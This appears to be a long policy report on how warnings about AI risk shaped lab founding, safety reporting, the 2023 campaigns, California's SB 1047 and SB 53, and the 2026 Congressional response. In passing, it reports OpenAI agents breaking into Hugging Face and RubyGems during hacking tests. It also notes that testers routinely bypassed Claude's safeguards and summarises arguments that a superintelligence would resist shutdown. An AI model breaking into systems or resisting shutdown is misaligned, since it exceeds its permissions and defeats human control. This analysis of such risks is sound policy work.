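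Some readers' objections were about evidence. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said nobody could predict the future by extending a line on a graph. These could be excuses for avoiding an unpleasant subject, as Witte's model predicts, or reasonable criticisms of a weak argument. A better test would be to answer the objection with new evidence and see whether the reader's view changed. Someone who was only avoiding the subject would probably find another objection.

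Field's test appears to be the only published experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read an alarming or a neutral text. No experiment appears to have measured whether alarm changes an engineering decision. Researchers could adapt the test of decision quality suggested earlier by asking engineers to review two imaginary products, one with a serious fault hidden in its test results. If alarm improved their judgement, they would find the fault more often without rejecting the safe product.

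### Building it first

Some of the people most worried about AI responded by building it. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

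Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. In their announcement, they said it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned against a race that left too little time for safety. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

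Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers needed access to those systems. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

These documents show that the founders gave danger as a reason for building AI, but not how much it mattered compared with curiosity, ambition or money. Altman had another reason to mention the danger to Musk, who had already called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. Anthropic published its statement two years after its founding, when it had a business to defend.

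Critics argue that alarm about AI risk sped up the race to build AI. Talented people and wealthy donors joined because they thought the stakes were enormous, and each attempt to put careful people in the lead added another competitor. People founded OpenAI partly because they worried about Google, and Anthropic partly because of disagreements within OpenAI. When ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

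*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the AI race as a collective action problem. A developer may want everyone to slow down but expect to gain nothing by slowing down alone. According to the paper, Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Governments use the same reasoning when they cite China to justify refusing to slow down.

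Defenders of the founders reply that someone would have built the technology anyway. DeepMind had been trying to build general AI since 2010, and in 2017 researchers at Google, which by then owned DeepMind, published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Defenders add that the founders brought safety researchers with them. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Critics can reply that this method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

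Some made-up numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company is the first to build very powerful AI, and 10% if a careful company is. If a careful company joins a race between careless ones and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and adds more than five percentage points to both risks, the overall risk ends up higher than it was before the company joined.

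The founders cannot settle the dispute, because they do not know what would have happened without them. Their rivals' records would be better evidence. If Google's budgets, chip orders and release dates hardly changed after OpenAI's main successes, OpenAI probably added little to the race. It would also help to know how soon other groups reached the same results independently. A gap of several years, rather than a few months, would suggest that OpenAI sped up the technology.

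Careful founders reduce the risk only if they act differently when caution puts them at a disadvantage, or if their rivals adopt safety methods they would not otherwise have used. Anthropic reported that it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This is some evidence of restraint, although Anthropic released Claude the following March, about four months after ChatGPT came out.

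### Fear of danger and fear of blame

An engineer who fears that an AI system could escape has a good reason to report a strange test result, but if she fears that her manager will blame her for it, she also has a reason to keep quiet. An alarming message could increase both fears, since a mistake looks worse when people think it could have led to a catastrophe.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found signs of this problem in hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes her 1996 study of eight units in two hospitals. She expected well-led units to have fewer drug errors, but investigators found more errors in units whose staff rated their nurse managers highly. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and correlated with ratings of the manager's coaching at 0.74.

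Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors investigators knew about only from voluntary reports. For errors they also found in patients' charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the rates. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the harsher units who felt like a naughty two-year-old after making a mistake.

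Eight units are too few to be sure, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those they detected. Later research is inconclusive. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found nine studies that compared objective safety records with how safe staff felt speaking up. Five found a significant relationship, but not always in the same direction. In two of them, staff who felt safer speaking up reported fewer errors, perhaps because they had discussed earlier mistakes and fixed the causes.

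People also stay silent about errors for reasons other than fear of punishment. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* describes interviews with 12 clinicians at an Australian hospital, only two of whom had reported an error in the previous year. The interviewees mentioned fear of repercussions, but also heavy workloads and confusion about how to use the reporting system. An AI company could have all these problems, so promising not to punish anyone might not be enough to get engineers to report more.

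If AI companies resemble hospitals in this respect, a company that records 40 safety incidents is not necessarily more dangerous than one that records four. Its employees may look harder for problems and report them more freely. A regulator who punished the company for its higher number would encourage all companies to look less carefully. Similarly, if reports rise after an alarming warning, the warning could have improved judgement even though the company's record looks worse.

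### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details.

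The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its own AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

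The public evidence does not show who is right. An AI company has good reasons to restrict some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model or repeat an attack. But outside investigators need candid answers from employees, and employees may hold back if they are unsure what they could be fired for.

The dismissals could discourage people from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already done so. Colleagues who do not know exactly which rule the researchers broke may avoid anything that looks similar, including legitimate conversations about safety. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating clearly what employees may tell an outside investigator and whom they should ask when unsure.

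OpenAI could also check whether its staff have become more reluctant to raise concerns. It could compare the faults that employees report with those that outside testers find, much as the hospital investigators compared voluntary reports with patients' charts. Counting concerns alone would not be enough, because a fall could mean that the company had fewer problems. If outsiders kept finding faults that employees had noticed but not reported, OpenAI could survey staff anonymously to find out why.

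## AI risk campaigns from 2023 to 2025 and the decisions that followed

Several governments acted on AI within months of the public warnings of 2023, and campaigners have claimed some credit. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and politicians could have reacted to those products even without the warnings.

A case study can test a claim of influence by checking the order of events, since a warning can't have caused a decision that officials had already made. Officials' own words are also evidence, although politicians sometimes cite a warning to justify what they wanted to do anyway. Researchers can also ask whether other causes would explain the decision equally well. For example, if ChatGPT alone had worried ministers, they would probably have concentrated on cheating, fake images and jobs. ChatGPT alone is therefore a weaker explanation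 for a new body that tests whether AI could escape human control.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

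The signatories warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and, unlike many people who raise the alarm about AI, recommended a specific action, a pause that outsiders could verify. But laboratories had little reason to believe this would work, because the signatories did not explain in the letter how anyone would verify a pause, and a laboratory that paused alone would have fallen behind its competitors.

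No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance" and said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). That resembles the pause the signatories wanted, but he did not give the letter as the reason, and Google was meanwhile building its Gemini model. Musk launched his own AI company in July. A year after the letter, Aguirre, who had organised it and had no reason to understate its success, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up.

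Politicians responded more than the laboratories did. In April 2023, twelve lawmakers working on the EU's AI Act signed *A call to action on very powerful AI* (European Parliament, 2023). They agreed with the letter's core message but not with "some of its more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many purposes) and called for a world summit on AI.

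The letter was not the lawmakers' only reason for reconsidering their work. They wrote that rapid progress and public access to powerful AI had prompted them, and EU governments had already proposed provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, before the letter. The letter probably strengthened an effort that had already begun. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The lawmakers treated an alarming message as a reason to re-examine the problem, then chose a different remedy and had several more months of negotiation in which to correct it. This is a fairly good example of careful decision-making, although the rules for these models did not apply until August 2025.

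Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told China Daily (2023) that a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation. The letter did well by that standard. Six months after it appeared, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that it had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. But campaigners can always name conversation as their goal after failing to get what they asked for. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its writers' credibility with AI developers, the people they most needed to persuade.

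### The extinction statement and Britain's response

The next warning was a single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The sentence recommended no policy, which made it easy for people who wanted different remedies to sign.

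Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He had already discussed the subject with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, in a meeting where the UK Government's record lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that Sunak asked the three men at this meeting why they had signed the statement, which was not published until six days later. He may have seen an early copy, or TIME's sources may have confused two conversations.

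Britain had also set up a £100 million AI taskforce in April, so the statement can't have caused that either, though it may have changed the taskforce's purpose. In April, ministers presented the taskforce mainly as a way to build British expertise in AI and encourage safe use of the technology. By autumn, its staff were preparing to test models for dangers.

The best evidence that the statement influenced policy is Sunak's speech of 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the statement in full and said that when the biggest developers of a technology warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. He then announced the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models, and confirmed plans for a world summit. He might have done both without the statement, but no other decision from this period has a clearer documented link to an extinction warning.

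Sunak did not seem panicked. He told people not to lose sleep over extinction and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His government published its analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. According to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, the results included a testing agreement between governments and companies and an international report on the science. Both would help governments estimate the risk more accurately. But Quartz reported that the summit never aimed to produce binding rules, and the legal scholar Gilad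 Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the declaration's only firm commitment was to meet again.

The institute was the more substantial result. The UK Government wanted it to move debate about AI from "the speculative and philosophical" towards the empirical, and to some extent it did. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, according to TIME, at least three of them before release. The institute and its American counterpart found in joint tests that people could routinely get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude.

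The earlier worked example shows what such testing could be worth. A measure that cost 4 had a benefit of 10 if the probability of harm was 5%, but only 2 if it was 1%. Suppose officials think the two probabilities are equally likely. If they adopt the measure without testing, its average benefit is 6, for a net gain of 2. If tests reveal the true probability, they adopt the measure only when it is 5%. They then gain 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3. The tests therefore add 1, before subtracting their own cost. If officials would reject the measure whatever the tests found, the tests would add nothing.

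The institute risked ending up in that last position. It had no legal power to delay a model or make a company fix one. It often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said that the tests could not rule out all risks. Sunak's decision was cheap, quick and easy to correct, and it gave the government better information. Its effect on safety, however, depended on later decisions by companies and ministers.

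### The American executive order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that no model then in public use had reached.

Fear seems to have played a part, but much of it came from demonstrations of the technology. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". PBS reported that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, which Reed said gave the president plenty more to worry about.

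Biden also had calmer sources of information. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings in the months before the order, according to Fortune (2023). Vice President Kamala Harris said at the signing ceremony that the administration's work on AI had begun before generative AI drew the world's attention (Biden, 2023). Klare (2023) linked the order to both growing public anxiety and the release of ChatGPT. None of this establishes that the pause letter or the extinction statement changed the order.

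The role of experts is better documented. The head of RAND, a research organisation, acknowledged that its staff had helped the White House draft the order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called that role "outsized" in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), although RAND said it had only offered initial recommendations for some provisions. People who worry about catastrophe can therefore influence policy by supplying text as well as by alarming the public. Alarm may have made officials more eager for the text, but the record doesn't show this.

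The order also provides some evidence that talk of extinction does not crowd out attention to present harms, because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Bletchley was narrower. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, though its organisers had argued that national governments could handle many present harms themselves. Funding for work on present harms did not clearly fall. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group so far.

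Biden's reporting rule was proportionate, since it affected only the largest developers and gave the government information it lacked. Its weakness was that a later president could cancel it with a signature.

### The charge that companies profit from alarm

Cruz also claimed in his letter that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Critics had made similar charges since May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models. Legislators who believe that AI could kill everyone may be more willing to require licences. Large companies have more lawyers and can obtain licences more easily than start-ups can, so they would then face fewer rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

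Aguirre replied that the companies were "aggressively lobbying against regulation" and had put profit above people. Many who gave the warnings also had no company to protect. Hinton, for example, had left Google to speak freely.

California's SB 1047 allows a rough test of the charge of regulatory capture. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, burdening the largest companies and sparing most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These reactions count against the idea that the whole industry wanted strict rules, but they do not rule out a narrower kind of capture, because a company may oppose a law that binds it and still welcome one that mainly burdens its competitors.

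Companies can also benefit when alarm leads to voluntary cooperation. British officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The companies refused, partly because they feared theft, and officials dropped the request. According to TIME, the officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important. A testing body that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw, and by July 2026 leading companies had weakened earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

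Legislators should check who would pay for a proposed rule, who would be exempt and whether anyone could enforce it. These checks can show that a rule favours large companies, even when the danger that prompted it is real.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill addressed mass casualties and huge financial losses, not extinction, but the debate quickly turned to doomsday. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill as a minimum response to catastrophic risk. Opponents said it would punish developers for imaginary dangers and drive them out of the state. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

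In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and feared that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness from companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also concluded that evidence linking AI models to weapons risks and loss of control had grown, even in the three months since its draft. Wiener used the recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after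 vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No general ban |
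| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | No such requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

Both texts also protected employees who reported dangers. The important change was replacing a duty to prevent harm with a duty to explain plans for preventing it.

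The new law meets several tests of a good decision. Legislators had an extra year of evidence and an independent review of the options. The costs are modest because the largest companies already published safety plans of some kind. The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year as the technology changes. Its weak point is its likely effect on risk. A company can comply by publishing an unambitious plan and following it, so r in the worked example may be small.

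Newsom's stated reasons do not fully explain his change of mind. SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest models, so his complaint that the earlier bill overlooked small ones would apply to it too. The politics had also shifted, with Anthropic endorsing the new bill and the industry as a whole opposing it less strongly. No catastrophe occurred in the intervening year, but that does not prove that the delay was harmless.

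The passage of SB 53, the calmer of the two bills, doesn't settle whether SB 1047 had been too timid, as Soares thought, or too controversial. SB 53 also demanded much less of companies, so its tone may have had little to do with its success. Separating the effects of tone and requirements would take a strong bill promoted calmly or a weak bill promoted with alarming arguments.

### Fear of a rival

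At the federal level, by contrast, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a new one to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House described the old requirements as onerous and a threat to American leadership.

At the next major summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". He also told European governments that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Within days, Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The United States dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name in June.

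Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen, argues that fear of a rival explains much of this. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that governments should give up safety rules to win the AI race and fix the problems afterwards. Each government fears what the other will do with a lead, so each removes rules that might slow its own companies, and both then face more dangerous AI.

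Abiri finds a milder version in China. President Xi Jinping has urged officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. China's rules on generative AI, published in July 2023, dropped a proposal for blanket advance licensing but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri admits that his evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because officials deliberate in private.

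According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold. A country must be able to turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead. Rules must slow its companies enough to matter. And the security it gains from leading must exceed the danger of moving fast with little oversight.

He challenges the first assumption with figures from Stanford University's *AI Index*. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but only 1.7% by February 2025. On a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri concludes that a country that drops its safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

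The figures support him only partly. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at harder work. Two models that chatbot users like almost equally may also differ more in how good they are at cyberattacks or military planning.

Defenders of speed can also argue that a short lead is enough, because if AI systems soon start to improve themselves, the first country to build them might pull ahead for good. A leading country might then have time to make its systems safe, an option that a country that is behind does not have. In July 2023, two months after signing the extinction statement, Amodei told Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Cruz argued against rules more bluntly when he announced a 2025 Senate hearing on the AI race,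 saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought a decisive advantage, but he doubts that it would.

Even if a short lead is valuable, repealing a rule protects it only if the rule slows companies down. If American companies are three months ahead and a testing requirement delays each model by two weeks, they are still ten or eleven weeks ahead. A four-month delay would erase the lead. Any delay from Biden's reporting rule was almost certainly closer to two weeks than to four months. The rule required a few companies to send the government test results, and hardly any model had crossed its threshold by January 2025.

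The repeal therefore looks poor on the criteria of decision quality, because it saved companies little and removed a source of information about risk. Trump asked officials to write an AI Action Plan, and they invited comments from industry and the public, but they published it in July, six months after the repeal. If Trump doubted the reporting rule, he could have measured its cost first.

It is less clear whether fear caused the repeal. The Republican Party had promised it in July 2024, complaining about left-wing ideas and obstacles to innovation rather than about China. The race argument is also much older than the campaigns of 2023. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET studied more than 4,000 news articles from 2012 to 2019 and found that the Americans who most often used the argument to press for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abiri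 says the idea persists because it serves powerful interests. If so, some of the people who talk about China may fear it less than they suggest.

AI companies used the argument. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws might undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. These requests fit the charge of regulatory capture better than the extinction statement does, because each company linked a frightening claim directly to a rule that would benefit it.

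Warnings about losing to China do not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which achieved some of what Congress had refused. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred taking a careful approach over getting extremely powerful AI first, though the group that commissioned the poll campaigns for caution.

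### The call for a ban

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would use the world's resources for its own ends and resist attempts to stop it, and humanity would have no second try. They propose an international ban, under which governments would monitor all large collections of advanced chips and be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

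The book became a bestseller, which is evidence that it drew attention. The following month the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". They included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry. More than 130,000 people have signed. The 2023 letter had called for a pause of six months. The new prohibition would instead last until its conditions were met, which could take decades.

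No national government had adopted such a ban by the end of 2025. Major laws often take years, so it is too early to say that the campaign failed. But neither the book nor the statement has a documented link to a government decision that year as clear as the one in Sunak's speech.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, object to such drastic measures. In a 2024 essay they argued that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from past ones, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a tested theory. Their estimates are therefore personal judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use them to justify severe restrictions on everyone.

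Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* added that such restrictions could backfire. If governments allowed only a few approved organisations to build powerful AI, those organisations would gain great power, and a single failure could do more damage. Fewer independent researchers would be looking for defences. In the earlier formula, this means r might be negative.

Supporters of a ban answer that a government that lets development continue is also relying on a personal judgement, that the risk is low enough. They add that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. This is a strong argument against waiting for a reliable probability, which may never arrive, but it does not show that a ban would work. A country that banned superintelligence while others continued might gain little safety, and a ban that lasted decades would harm people who could have had better medicines.

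Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much weaker against modest measures. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research to reduce the uncertainty, all of which would be useful whether or not superintelligence is near. Most of SB 53 fits that description, as does the British institute's testing.

The October statement lacked much of the detail a ban would need. It did not specify how many scientists would make a consensus, who would measure public support, or where ordinary AI research ends and work on superintelligence begins. Legislators turning it into law would have had to settle those questions and decide what to do about countries that refused to join.

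## The warnings of September 2026 and the response in Congress

Less than a year after the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a departing AI researcher's post on X prompted dozens of members of Congress to call for action within three days. Seven weeks before the post, OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems. The two cases allow a rough comparison of how legislators respond to an alarming statement and to an alarming event.

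### From Coxon's post to Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Solender reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity by leaving.

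Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that Coxon wanted more coordination across the industry and did not want companies to settle safety questions in private. His most quoted sentence, about what AI developers believe, contained no recommendation.

Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent, and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". On 12 September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

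Industry insiders had given similar warnings for months. Anthropic had called for a slowdown or suspension in June, and Sam Altman had suggested in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described Coxon's post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings. Solender credits Coxon with starting the rush in Congress. Giving up money may have made him more convincing, but members may also have been reacting to the whole series of warnings.

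By the weekend, legislators had new evidence to consider as well as other people's opinions. Wimbish and Dayen mention reports that week that Anthropic had stopped several scientists whose work could have led to biological weapons, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. But on 9 September, before those reports appeared, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had already asked for a special session of Congress, so the warnings are the most likely cause of the earliest calls for action.

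### What members of Congress proposed

Most of those who called for action were Democrats, along with a handful of Republicans. By 15 September they were discussing proposals at very different stages:

| Proposal | Main supporters | Text in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Special session on AI | Luna (Republican) | A post that named no remedy |
| AI select committee | Ruben Gallego and Ted Lieu (Democrats) | No bill, and party leaders undecided |
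| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A bill promised "soon" |
| Compulsory kill switch | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Bill introduced in July |
| Published safety plans, audits and incident reports (FRONTIER Act) | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Bill introduced in July |
| Federal programme to test advanced AI | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Existing Senate bill |

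All three proposals with a full text predated Coxon's warning and had sponsors from both parties. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the warnings had revived these bills. The same thing had happened with the Patriot Act. If alarm mainly helps proposals that already exist, the quality of the resulting policy depends on how well people prepared those proposals before the alarm.

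The vaguer proposals had some merit. A select committee could compare remedies before choosing one, and it would give members time to hear from people who disagree. The pause and the ban were much more drastic, and their sponsors would still have to define "advanced AI" and "superintelligence" before anyone could estimate the cost of either.

Members also differed in how hard they thought the problem was. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called it "so straightforward" compared with reducing the deficit. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Landsman's remark would score low on integrative complexity, though one comment to a reporter is a poor guide to how carefully he would legislate.

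Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. In their letter they relied on recent attacks by AI agents, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" that such agents could damage computer systems. Colleagues who thought extinction was far-fetched could accept that argument.

### Why nothing passed in September

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the industry's fears of extinction were overstated. He told reporters that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its "edge to China". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reported that President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and that Republican senators hardly discussed AI rules at their policy lunch on 15 September. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate,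 did not expect a vote.

Johnson responded to a warning about extinction by framing AI as a race. His advice also did not account for the competitive pressure that AI company employees had described in their July petition.

Coxon's message may not be to blame for the lack of action. On the day of Solender's first report, the House was due to meet for only four more days before a six-week recess and the November elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, and bills were already stalling at that stage before Coxon was publicly known. Trump had also opposed AI regulation for years and may simply not have believed the warning, so his "hoax" post is weak evidence of defensive avoidance.

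The senior Democrat who thought extreme predictions undermine credibility said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." This lawmaker, who spoke anonymously, was not persuaded about extinction but still supported a select committee, because otherwise the lawmaker's own staff would have to spend time learning about AI.

### The July break-in and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections for future tests, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

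Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Lieu's press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe its main terms:

- Developers of the most powerful systems must keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.
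- The law covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Companies must report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department can order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence.
- Companies can be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

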